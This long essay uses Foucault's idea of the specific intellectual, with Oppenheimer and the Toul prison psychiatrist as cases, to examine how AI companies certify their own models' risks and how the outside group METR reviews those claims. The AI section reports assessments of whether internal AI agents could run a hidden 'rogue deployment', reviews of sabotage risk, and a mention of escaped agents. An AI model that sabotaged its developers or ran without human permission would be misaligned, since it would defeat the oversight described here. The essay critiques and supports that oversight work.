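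She doubts that silence is the remedy, because people who want a prophet can find another one, or may conclude that nothing can be done because he recommends nothing. She also argues that his own account of freedom didn't require him to be silent. It requires only that people have several courses open to them and can resist the one they are offered. An intellectual can say what he thinks should happen, and his readers can ignore him. This seems right, and it applies even more to experts. A pharmacologist who knows that a drug damages the liver does not respect anyone's freedom by refusing to say whether to stop taking it.

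Foucault did not give up universal principles entirely, either. To illustrate how the specific intellectual abandons the universal, *La marche des idées* quotes his rule that one should be respectful when a "singularity" rises up and intransigent "when power infringes the universal". But an intellectual who follows the second half of this rule has to believe that there is something universal for power to infringe, as Voltaire did in the Calas case.

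Foucault applied his refusal to the psychiatrists' reports as well. In an interview published in 1980, which Godin quotes, he said that he had played his political role by showing the problem in all its complexity and raising so many doubts that no reformer or head of a psychiatrists' union could now say "this is what must be done". He expected this unease to produce far more radical changes than any help he might give drafting a law on psychiatric reports. But the courts kept asking for the reports in the meantime, and the psychiatrists who had to write them could not respond just by expressing unease.

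## Atomic scientists, prison doctors and the limits of the specific intellectual

J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, and Foucault places him at the transition to the specific intellectual. In *Truth and Power*, Foucault explains that atomic scientists could use their specialist knowledge to speak for everyone because the weapons threatened everyone. He also thinks that Oppenheimer was the first intellectual whom political powers "hounded" for what he knew, whereas earlier intellectuals had suffered for their general opinions. Foucault doesn't recount what happened to Oppenheimer, and the events only partly support his claim.

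### Oppenheimer and the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and American officials had to decide whether to rush to build a hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons development, put the question to an advisory committee that Oppenheimer chaired. Eight members met at the end of October and unanimously advised against a crash programme.

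Some of their reasons were technical. Nobody knew whether the existing design would work, and trying it would use up reactor capacity needed for ordinary atomic bombs. Other reasons were moral. Six members, including Oppenheimer, wrote that the hydrogen bomb might become a weapon of genocide and that nobody should ever produce it. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". On 31 January 1950, President Truman ordered the work to go ahead. The committee had been right to doubt the design it examined, but in 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found one that worked, and Oppenheimer largely dropped his opposition.

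Foucault describes the atomic scientists' intervention as a protest that concerned the whole world. The 1949 report was secret, so it was hardly a protest in that sense. Oppenheimer was answering a question from officials, as experts do, although he and his colleagues went well beyond physics when they wrote about genocide.

In November 1953 a former congressional official, William Borden, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. The commission suspended his security clearance the next month. Most of its charges concerned his friendships with Communists in the 1930s and early 1940s. He had also lied to security officers in 1943 about a friend's hint that scientists could pass information to the Soviet Union. The commission also charged that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb and discouraged others from working on it.

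A three-man board heard the case in April and May 1954. It found Oppenheimer loyal and good at keeping secrets, then voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commissioners agreed by four votes to one on 29 June, a day before his consultant's contract ran out. They cited his associations and defects of character, and said his opinions on the hydrogen bomb had played no part, but Los Alamos National Laboratory lists his opposition to the bomb among the supposed character flaws behind the ruling. The commissioners' denial isn't very convincing, since the board's majority had called his conduct over the bomb disturbing.

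In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, the US energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the decision because the commission had followed a flawed process and broken its own rules. Among other things, the FBI had listened in on Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers. Granholm did not hold a new hearing on the charges.

Foucault says Oppenheimer was pursued for his knowledge, but most likely opponents such as Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, wanted him out because of his advice and used his past associations against him. Those associations alone can't explain the timing, because army security officers knew about most of them when the army cleared him in 1943, and the commission reviewed his file and cleared him again in 1947. By 1954 the country was far more frightened of Communists, and he had given advice that powerful people resented. But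 Fermi and Rabi had condemned the hydrogen bomb in stronger words and kept their clearances, so his advice alone can't explain why he was singled out.

Foucault is closer to the truth if he means that officials feared the authority that Oppenheimer's knowledge of bombs gave to his advice. He is wrong if he means that they feared the knowledge itself, since plenty of cleared physicists knew as much. Officials would not have needed a security hearing for a novelist who called the hydrogen bomb evil. The penalty also fits this reading. Oppenheimer kept his job as head of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and could say what he liked, but he could no longer see secret reports, so he spoke about nuclear weapons as an outsider with increasingly outdated information.

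### The prison group and Édith Rose

Foucault had direct experience of his other case. Gortler (2026), in *Foucault and the Prisons Information Group's Counter-subjectivation*, dates his activity in the Groupe d'information sur les prisons (Prisons Information Group) from February 1971 to December 1972. The group grew out of hunger strikes by imprisoned Maoists, whose organisation the government had banned in May 1970. The strikers first demanded political prisoner status, then widened their protest to conditions for all prisoners.

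According to *Le Groupe d'information sur les prisons* (Janvier, 2007), their supporters knew two ways to take up such a cause. They could put the bourgeoisie on trial in a people's tribunal, as Sartre and the Maoists had done in the mining town of Lens, or set up a commission of inquiry to establish neutral facts and prompt a reform. Foucault and his partner, the sociologist Daniel Defert, rejected both and decided to collect information from prisoners and publish it. In *Attacking Prison Society*, the English edition of two texts from the time, Foucault insisted that the prisoners themselves were the investigators, and that the aim was to attack an oppressive power, not to make it more bearable.

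The group circulated about a thousand questionnaires on matters such as visits, letters and cells. Prison rules forbade this, so relatives smuggled copies in or read the questions aloud during visits. Brich (2008), in *The Groupe d'information sur les prisons*, reports that the group received about 50 answers, at a time when France had some 29,000 prisoners. Another twenty or so prisoners and ex-prisoners sent letters, diaries or accounts of prison life. The group said it wasn't conducting a survey, and it had far too few responses for one.

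On 5 December 1971, prisoners mutinied at Toul, in eastern France. After several hostage-takings elsewhere, the justice minister had cancelled Christmas parcels under pressure from the prison staff unions. Toul's director was also notoriously harsh. The mutineers climbed onto the roofs, where people in the town could see them, and took no hostages. *La France à la fin des Trente Glorieuses* (Boyer, 2025) quotes their slogan, "no blood, no escape, no Clairvaux". Clairvaux was a prison where a hostage-taking had ended in deaths that September. The prisoners at Toul knew that nobody would listen to their demands if they killed someone.

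Édith Rose, the prison's psychiatrist, then wrote an open letter to President Georges Pompidou. She described violence she had witnessed against prisoners, including keeping them in restraints for days. Artières (2004) recounts in *Les mutins, la psychiatre et l'aumônier* how Foucault read her report aloud at a press conference in Toul. He and the actress Simone Signoret then bought a page of *Le Monde* to print it. The group also published a statement in which she said that society "must be informed about the way in which it is protected" (quoted in Viewpoint Magazine). The authorities dismissed her.

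Toul prisoners had accurately told the group about restraint belts as early as the spring of 1971, apparently without much public effect. In December a doctor reported what she had seen in a letter that filled a page of a national newspaper and made the prisoners' claims more credible. Foucault's account of status would predict this difference in response, but her profession can't explain all of it, because the mutiny had put Toul in the news by then.

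Artières counts Rose among Foucault's models for the specific intellectual, though *Truth and Power* does not mention her. She fits the description well, since she reported precise facts that she knew because of her post.

Foucault ignored another witness who fitted the description nearly as well. Abbé Velten had been the prison's chaplain for seventeen years and negotiated with the mutineers at the authorities' request. He later said publicly that the authorities had manipulated him, and he lost his post too. Artières explains Foucault's silence partly by the fact that Velten had said nothing when the group first asked for testimony. More importantly, Velten blamed one director's excesses, whereas Rose's account treated Toul as an example of the whole prison system.

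But Velten also had a post, first-hand knowledge and something to lose, which is all that Foucault's definition requires. Foucault seems to have wanted specific intellectuals who criticised the whole system, but his definition doesn't include this political preference. The chaplain may have been right about the director, who already had a reputation for brutality from a revolt at Nîmes in 1966.

### What the prison campaign achieved

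The campaign won prisoners the right to read daily newspapers, and former prisoners later formed their own organisation, the Comité d'action des prisonniers (Prisoners' Action Committee). About thirty more revolts followed the one at Toul, and the ministry of justice had to open an inquiry. Boyer credits the testimonies the group collected with helping to bring a neglected subject into public debate. The government reformed the prisons in 1975, after a new wave of revolts in the summer of 1974 and the election of a new president, so nobody can say how much of the reform the group caused. The reform relaxed the rules for many prisoners but also created high-security wings that kept others in near-isolation.

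In their 1972 conversation, Deleuze and Foucault expected small demands to achieve more than they did. Deleuze said that a reform becomes a revolution when the people concerned demand it themselves, because the system is too fragile to tolerate anything. But the prison system continued after prisoners won the right to newspapers.

Deleuze later said that Foucault remembered only having lost and thought the whole effort useless. Janvier argues instead that the group succeeded because prisoners became a collective force that could negotiate. They did negotiate at Toul, but the revolt ended when police stormed the prison and officials transferred many inmates. Janvier also measures success by whether something new happened, regardless of whether prisons improved, but almost any protest would meet that standard.

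By 1976 Foucault thought the prison struggle had become isolated. In *Truth and Power* he says it had developed "in solitary", among social workers and ex-prisoners, and had lost touch with the forces that could have helped it grow. He blames a naive ideology that presented the criminal as an innocent victim, a pure rebel and a future revolutionary all at once. He says most people had good reason to reject this view, and that they tolerated stronger police and courts because they had also learned to fear criminals.

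The criticism is fair, but Foucault had encouraged some of what he was criticising. In a 1972 interview, he said that only 3,000 to 4,000 of France's 30,000 prisoners were criminals properly speaking, and called the rest "small fry". Viewpoint Magazine notes that he also quoted Victor Hugo's description of crime as a "coup d'état from below". The prisoners themselves were often more practical. The demands the group published in 1972 included a transistor radio in each cell, longer visits and the right to buy paperbacks.

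Brich's simpler explanation for the isolation is that the famous people left. Newspapers had covered the group largely because of Foucault and Sartre, even though the group wanted to be anonymous. Once the ex-prisoners' committee existed, the intellectuals stepped back and press attention fell. In 1976 Defert and the sociologist Jacques Donzelot, another early member, asked in an article what response the committee was getting. If Brich is right, the campaign had depended on the kind of prestige that Foucault thought was disappearing.

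### The dangers Foucault lists, and one he leaves out

One warning Foucault draws from this experience is that a specific intellectual may never get beyond the immediate demands of one sector. Prisoners may win access to newspapers, for example, while the courts go on sentencing as before.

Parties or trade unions that control a local struggle may also manipulate the specific intellectual. The Maoists had their own plans for the prisons, because they saw prisoners as the vanguard of a revolution. In an interview that Janvier quotes, Foucault complained that their newspaper, *La Cause du peuple*, had refused to print a text by prisoners because it preferred rooftop revolts.

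The danger Foucault stresses most is that the struggle cannot grow because it lacks a wider strategy or outside support. The group had made this more likely by refusing on principle to propose reforms. That refusal kept it from becoming another adviser to the prison service, but it also left sympathetic judges and members of parliament with no proposal to support. Another danger is that only a few small groups will follow the specific intellectual.

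All these dangers concern how far a struggle spreads. The list leaves out the danger of losing one's post, which the drug company's pharmacologist risks and which happened to Oppenheimer, Rose and Velten. Zola could keep writing about the army from exile, but Rose could not report on what happened at Toul after her dismissal. An expert in her position may get only one chance to speak, and colleagues who see what happens to her may decide to stay silent.

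Foucault concludes that the specific intellectual's role should be "reconsidered but not abandoned". He mentions important results in psychiatry as evidence that local struggles can work, but does not say what they were.

### Does the intellectual still speak for others?

The literary theorist Gayatri Chakravorty Spivak made the best-known criticism of the group's idea of itself in *Can the Subaltern Speak?* (1988). "Subaltern" means people society has placed so low that they have no recognised way to make themselves heard. Spivak was criticising the 1972 conversation, in which Deleuze declares, "There is no more representation".

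Spivak replies that "representation" has two meanings, for which German has separate words. *Vertreten* means acting on someone's behalf, as a lawyer or a member of parliament does, and *darstellen* means depicting someone, as a portrait does. An intellectual who refuses to act on people's behalf still depicts them whenever he publishes something about them. If he says he is only letting them speak, he makes himself "transparent", and readers don't think to ask about his choices.

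Brich shows that the group made many choices in writing its questions and presenting the answers. It wrote the questions in polished French, though many prisoners struggled to read. Foucault's preface says that former prisoners helped to draft the questions, but historians of the group attribute them to young philosophers and sociologists around him. The first booklet opens with a completed questionnaire from a Maoist hunger striker who complained that he could not get Marxist publications. No other answer in the booklet expressed clear political views.

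Spivak also objects that Foucault presents prisoners as people who simply know their situation and can state it, even though in his own theory discourses shape the people who speak. Brich quotes a partial answer from the scholar Keith Gandal, who accepts that the group gave prisoners new identities by getting them to describe their experiences. Gandal defends these identities because they connected prisoners with people outside, whereas the old identity of "convict" had cut them off.

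The best reply to Spivak gives up Deleuze's slogan and defends what the group did. In a 1975 interview, Foucault acknowledged that his privileged position had helped to turn the prisoners' demands into a discourse of their own, so he did not always pretend to be transparent. The group also published demands for radios and paperbacks despite its own refusal of reform, and former prisoners then continued the campaign without it. When someone has to depict people who can't publish for themselves, it matters a great deal whether those people can answer back. The group did fairly well at allowing this, though a prisoner who never saw a questionnaire had no chance to answer.

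Rose's letter is easier to defend. She depicted prisoners, but as a witness to particular acts, and she didn't need their permission to say she had seen someone hurt them. Spivak's objection would apply if Rose had also said what the prisoners wanted.

### Amateurs and collectives

The Palestinian-American critic Edward Said worried about experts' dependence on their professions. In *Representations of the Intellectual* (1994), he defends the amateur, someone who acts out of care for an issue rather than for reward and refuses to stay within a speciality. He argues that professionals learn to respect the boundaries of their field and drift towards the institutions that employ them. Said also discusses Foucault's idea of the specific intellectual and says Oppenheimer became a sort of commissar of American science.

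Said also describes how experts use credentials to silence critics. Mathematicians listened with interest to the linguist Noam Chomsky even though he had no degree in their subject, but foreign policy specialists tried to dismiss his criticism of American policy because he lacked the proper qualifications. This is a good argument against leaving politics to specific intellectuals, because citizens have the right to judge a war.

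But an amateur could not have written Rose's report, because amateurs could not get into Toul prison. Most of what an outsider knows about a closed institution comes from someone who works there or is locked up in it. Said also defines the amateur by motive, and Rose fits that part of the definition, since she risked her job for no reward. The amateur and the specific intellectual are more compatible than Said's contrast suggests. Oppenheimer needed his training to judge whether the hydrogen bomb would work, but he was as much an amateur as anyone else when he argued that nobody should build it.

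Said is right that independence helps, as the events at Toul illustrate. Foucault was a professor at the Collège de France, so the prison service could not sack him for reading out a report. The report relied on Rose's knowledge, and Foucault helped make it public from his safer position.

Pierre Bourdieu, a French sociologist and Foucault's colleague at the Collège, thought cooperation of this kind should be permanent. From the late 1980s he called for a "collective intellectual", a group of researchers from different fields who would pool their knowledge and intervene together. He thought neither a great writer with opinions on everything nor a lone specialist could match governments and companies, which employ teams of experts. Members of the collective would also criticise one another's work before it reached the public. After the French strikes of 1995, he founded the group Raisons d'agir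 ("reasons to act"), which published short, cheap books by researchers and journalists.

Foucault's defenders can answer that the prison group was already a collective. It brought together magistrates, lawyers, journalists, doctors and psychologists, and it published without individual names. It also included former prisoners and prisoners' families, whom Bourdieu's plan tends to leave out, since a collective of researchers would have treated them mainly as subjects of study.

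Still, Bourdieu's proposal would have dealt with some of the group's weaknesses. A lasting organisation might have kept up the pressure after Foucault left, and other doctors could have checked Rose's account and defended her when she lost her job. But officials can ignore a collective too. All eight of the eminent experts on the committee advised against the hydrogen bomb, and Truman overruled them within about three months.

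## How AI companies certify the risks of their own models

Outsiders learned how the prison at Toul restrained its inmates because a psychiatrist who worked there wrote about it. Frontier AI companies are also hard for outsiders to observe, and most of what the public knows about the dangers of their models comes from documents the companies write. A few outside groups now check some of these documents, including METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies whether developers might lose control of advanced AI systems.

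### From a threshold to a decision

A company starts with a safety framework, a policy that names the capabilities it would treat as dangerous and sets a threshold for each. One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Staff test each new model and may survey colleagues who have used it. They write up the results in a system card, which describes one model, or in a risk report, where the company argues how large the risks from its models are. Somebody then decides whether a model has reached a threshold and how to respond.

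Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind divide this work in similar ways. They revise their frameworks often, so the table describes the versions in force in late 2025.

| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework that sets the thresholds | Responsible Scaling Policy | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Safety Framework |
| Who weighs the evidence first | Staff who write and review an internal report | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff | Staff who prepare a "safety case", an argument that the risk is acceptable |
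| Who decides | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer | The company's leadership | Corporate bodies such as its AGI Safety Council |

OpenAI's board could reverse a decision by the leadership. Anthropic's chief executive had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who help choose the board. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust may now ask for an outside review of a risk report, but had not done so by August 2026.

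In a French criminal court, lawmakers fixed the question, psychiatrists answered it and a jury decided whether to believe them. A frontier AI company does all three for its own models, partly because its staff know the models best and partly because few people elsewhere had thought about such thresholds when the first frameworks appeared. One exception was METR, which reviews a kind of document it helped to invent. It says on its website that it prototyped the idea of tying a company's safeguards to measured capabilities, and that many developers later adopted policies built on this idea.

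A company can also change its own rules. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, complained in October 2026 that the third version of Anthropic's policy had dropped the company's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. He also objected that a separate "frontier compliance framework" contained nothing binding about models used only inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended both changes as necessary for flexibility, according to the summary of his reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

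Amodei has a point, because tests go out of date quickly and a company bound by an obsolete one might stop for no good reason. But a company benefits most from flexibility when it is about to cross a threshold, which is also when outsiders most need the threshold to stay fixed.

### Sixteen employees and a missing answer

In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report with a section on automated research and development. The fear is that AI systems able to do research could help to build dangerous technologies, including more capable AI, faster than people could keep up. Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable one, automating research in any field was very low. As set out in METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the argument went roughly like this:

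1. AI research is the field that Anthropic understands best, so it can serve as an early proxy for other fields.
2. Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, the point where it could fully automate AI research.
3. That is enough to consider the risk from automated research low for now.

Anthropic would once have used tests to support the second step, but its models now scored so well on most of its autonomy tests that the results were no longer very informative. It therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

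Five of the 16 participants at first answered differently. Anthropic followed up and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

But one of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told the reviewers privately that this person "was clearly answering something different", and it counted the missing answer as a negative one. METR treated this as a significant problem in its original review. An accurate summary would have been that one person did not directly answer and that, after the follow-up, the other fifteen put the chance below 50 per cent. METR expected Anthropic to correct the sentence, so it dropped the complaint from an updated version.

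Miscounting one person in sixteen barely changed the figures, but it mattered because the survey was the main evidence and because "none of the participants" sounds like a unanimous finding, which Anthropic did not have.

The available answers were a bigger problem. Suppose all 16 employees had thought there was a 40 per cent chance that the model could replace a researcher. All would have ticked "unlikely", and Anthropic could truthfully have reported that they agreed, yet a 40 per cent chance is not very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1 per cent", or letting people write in their own number.

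The survey's wording may also have influenced people's answers. Its title mentioned the safety level at stake, its opening line described it as one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out, and the crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered the wording and the small sample minor flaws.

It also rated the follow-up a minor flaw, since employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a form. The reviewers had seen only summaries of the conversations, but these gave them no reason to suspect strong pressure. Even a polite follow-up biases the results if the company contacts only the employees whose answers suggest danger. Those who overrated the model because they misread the question get a chance to correct their answers, but those who underrated it for the same reason don't, so corrections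 can only make the model look safer.

METR also doubted that employees can judge such things well. In a randomised trial it had run in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had sped them up, when the tools had slowed them down.

The other steps of the argument had weaknesses too. METR thought AI research was probably a good early proxy for other fields, but it wanted an argument for this and admitted that it lacked the expertise in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to check. It was less satisfied with the last step. AI systems might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of research. Even without full automation, this could speed up progress enormously and bring much the same dangers.

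### The right answer for the wrong reasons

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied on its own evaluations of Opus 4.6, including estimates of how long a task the model could complete. It also noted that the model had been in public use for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a risky field of science. The reviewers wrote that they would likely have disagreed with the conclusion if they had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report.

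This is like a doctor signing a sick note without examining an employee who really has influenza. METR rated the reasoning and the conclusion separately, so it did not infer that the model was dangerous because the survey was flawed, or that the survey was sound because the verdict was correct.

Its own evidence has limits that its review does not dwell on. Months of uneventful public use could not have justified releasing the model, because that evidence did not exist yet. The argument also works only for publicly available models. A lack of outside reports shows very little about a model that a company keeps to itself, and by the summer some of Anthropic's most important models were unreleased.

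### Was it twice as fast?

Anthropic's next report, *Risk Report* (2026), was published in August, runs to 186 pages and covers the company's models up to 15 July. Its table of contents lists changes to the threshold for automated AI research, to the scope of redactions and to how the company reviews such reports. It also lists Claude's review of one of the risk assessments. Claude is Anthropic's own AI model, so its review can hardly count as independent.

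The new threshold concerns how fast AI is improving, so it covers the gap METR found in February's argument, whether or not the criticism prompted the change. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold's two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect that its models' capabilities are improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI's work caused the speed-up, rather than more computing power or other inputs.

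In the public report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

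Nobody can measure the pace of research to two decimal places. If an estimate of 1.97 could be wrong by even 0.2 in either direction, the true figure might be anything from 1.77 to 2.17, and the odds that it is above two are close to even. The public report's "Not yet by a factor of 2" presents that as a no. The sentence may have been true, but only readers of the private report knew how narrow the margin was.

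METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) again distinguishes how much risk a model poses from whether it has crossed a threshold. The reviewers agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

The two findings are compatible because an early warning threshold is meant to be reached while the risk is still low. The threshold's importance depends on what the company must do after reaching it. In the February report, Anthropic had said that its risk reports would have to become more comprehensive if it became less confident that Opus 4.6 fell short of automating research. This is a mild sanction, in Foucault's sense of what follows from accepting a statement as true, because it takes some staff time but doesn't require the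 company to stop anything.

The statement also matters outside the framework. By early November Anthropic had told prospective investors, in its filing to sell shares in the United States, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself and had not seen the redacted evidence, thought Anthropic had already met it. A speed-up that counts as a warning in a risk report could look like good news to a shareholder, so Anthropic's financial interest doesn't obviously favour a high number or a low one.

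### Who could stop or change a review

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk documents for about a year by then. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) dealt with the risk that two earlier models might sabotage their users or developers, which Anthropic had called very low but not negligible. In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Opus 4.6. Anthropic let the reviewers read unredacted versions of both reports.

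Access of this kind comes with conditions, which changed several times during 2026. The table compares four of METR's projects.

| Project | What METR could see | What a company could do | What companies removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of February's section on automated research | Supporting documents and answers to questions | Veto the review or redact it | Nothing |
| Assessment of four companies, February to March | Their most capable internal models and a wide range of private information | Leave silently, or redact or anonymise its own information | Some supporting details |
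| Review of August's section on misalignment, published in October | The internal version of the risk report | Veto the review or redact it | Nothing |
| Assessment of the pace of research at Anthropic, published in November | Internal data, scores of unreleased models and staff interviews | Redact anything not already public | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is the only one of these projects to look beyond Anthropic. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that the agents plausibly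 had all three for a small rogue deployment but lacked the means to make one that would be very hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. METR sent them a draft a week before publication to notify them, and made small changes for accuracy. But until a company had approved the release of its private information, it could withdraw without anyone disclosing that it had taken part.

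This exit clause makes it hard to judge the industry from the report. Readers can't tell whether any company besides these four joined and then left, or why. If companies are likelier to leave when the findings are bad, those that remain will look safer than the full group that started. Even if no company used the clause, it could give evaluators a reason to be gentle, since they know a company can leave.

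METR acknowledged that its work depends on good working relationships with companies, and that this affected the project's design and smaller decisions. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It mentioned redactions only if it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it said was a subjective judgement.

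METR nevertheless said that it stood by its conclusions. This defence is reasonable within limits, because omitting a weak and irrelevant criticism doesn't make the remaining claims false. But a customer or legislator would want comparisons between companies, and the evaluators avoided them so that the project could go ahead.

The October review was much smaller. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe it as relatively lightweight and based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. The reviewers say that they clarified some wording and improved part of their method after Anthropic's comments, but changed none of their conclusions. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz summed up METR's position as questioning the report's methodology while affirming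 that the risk was low.

Anthropic's power to veto publication of METR's reviews affects what outsiders can infer even if the company never used it, because the public might never have learned of a harsh review that was blocked. The published reviews criticised Anthropic quite sharply, which is some evidence that it was not using its veto to suppress criticism. The evidence would be stronger if METR could promise that every review it had finished was now public.

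### The assessment that Anthropic mostly redacted

METR had far better access for the November assessment. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small team spent 11 weeks on it between August and October, examined internal data on released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic could decline individual requests. The team did not ask for or receive the chance to try the unreleased models.

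Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Brinsa, the team also said that 1.3 times or three times the old pace would not have surprised them. The public part of the evidence is an index that combines many test results. Scores on it rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, but this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how hard the tests are, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. A slow period at Anthropic before the autumn of 2025 could also make the later speed-up look larger than it was.

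The team was confident that faster growth in computing power could not explain the change. It subjectively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up by October 2026. Outsiders can check this part least, because much of the evidence for it is missing from the published version.

Employees also voted in informal polls, with emoji reactions, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. It may seem odd that people could be 12 times faster when progress has only doubled. Cotra shows how both could be true:

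- A model's capabilities depend on the computing power used to train it and on how efficient the training methods are. If AI speeds up only the work on methods, methods have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. She uses a range of two to three times.
- Better methods come from researchers' labour and from computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight, progress grows with the square root of labour. Improving methods two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labour (2² to 3²).
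- Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times as much.

Cotra calls the result very uncertain, and its closeness to 12 is easy to overinterpret. The simple model could be wrong, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. People outside Anthropic had already questioned an earlier, smaller figure. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls a fourfold gain very unlikely if it means that people get as much done in an hour with AI as in four hours without it.

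The redactions are harder to deal with than the uncertainty. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that the team could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence the team found most informative for those conclusions. METR had the right to disclose this and published a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to Brinsa, METR conceded that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

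News reports could not include all these qualifications. In the summary line of a story, AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year before, according to "an independent monitoring group". Most people who came across the claim will have had to accept it because of who made it. Their acceptance depended mostly on the last item in Foucault's list, the status of the people who say what counts as true.

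### Anthropic's reason, and how far it reaches

Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer and one of its co-founders, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to develop AI faster.

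Part of this argument is persuasive even to someone who distrusts the company. If the danger is that AI research is moving too fast, a report that every competitor could use to speed up would add to the danger it described. A virologist may have a similar reason to leave some methods out of a paper.

But the same reason also protects Anthropic's lead over its rivals, and outsiders can't tell the two purposes apart. A recipe for training a model faster is plainly useful to a competitor, while an estimate of how much of the speed-up comes from AI seems less useful to competitors and more useful to the public. METR's team could presumably have an opinion on whether Anthropic drew the line in the right place, but the published summary reports the company's rationale without endorsing it.

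The two reviews Anthropic could have vetoed were published in full, while the one for which METR had the best access lost most of its evidence. This is probably because reviewers who see only a risk report learn few trade secrets, so the company has little to remove. As reviewers see more, they become better placed to reach a correct conclusion but less able to show anyone else how they reached it.

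The evidence could be checked without publishing everything. A second team, chosen by somebody other than Anthropic, could read the same evidence and say whether it agrees. Mowshowitz (2026) suggests in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Congress should demand the full report. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but preferred a redacted report to none, and praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation.

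There is some sign that the team was not just confirming what it already believed. Mowshowitz notes that METR had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that Ryan Greenblatt, who investigated OpenAI's escaped agents for Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. People who change their minds after seeing evidence may have misread it, but they are less likely to have set out to find it.

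### Independent of whose money?

METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it does not accept donations from employees of frontier companies or at their direction. Most of its income comes from gifts by individuals and foundations, and a small part comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. It has a conflict-of-interest policy and says it will disclose any conflicts it can't avoid. AI companies do, however, give it large amounts of free use of their models.

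METR's donors include Longview Philanthropy's pooled funds, the Astralis Foundation and people acting on recommendations from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, all large funders of AI safety. Any influence from this funding would presumably lead METR to take AI risk seriously. Even so, METR called the risk from Opus 4.6 very low when the evidence it had was poor.

METR depends on companies for access to their models. A company can't cut METR's salaries, but it can decline to share its next model. This may explain which models METR has reported on. METR lists fifteen reports on particular models since March 2023. Twelve were partnerships covering models from OpenAI or Anthropic, including a pre-release review of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The other three covered Chinese models that anyone could download, without company involvement. None was about a Google model, although Google took part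 in METR's assessment of four companies. METR has published the most criticism of the company that has given it the most access, so a lack of criticism of Google doesn't show that Google's evidence is better.

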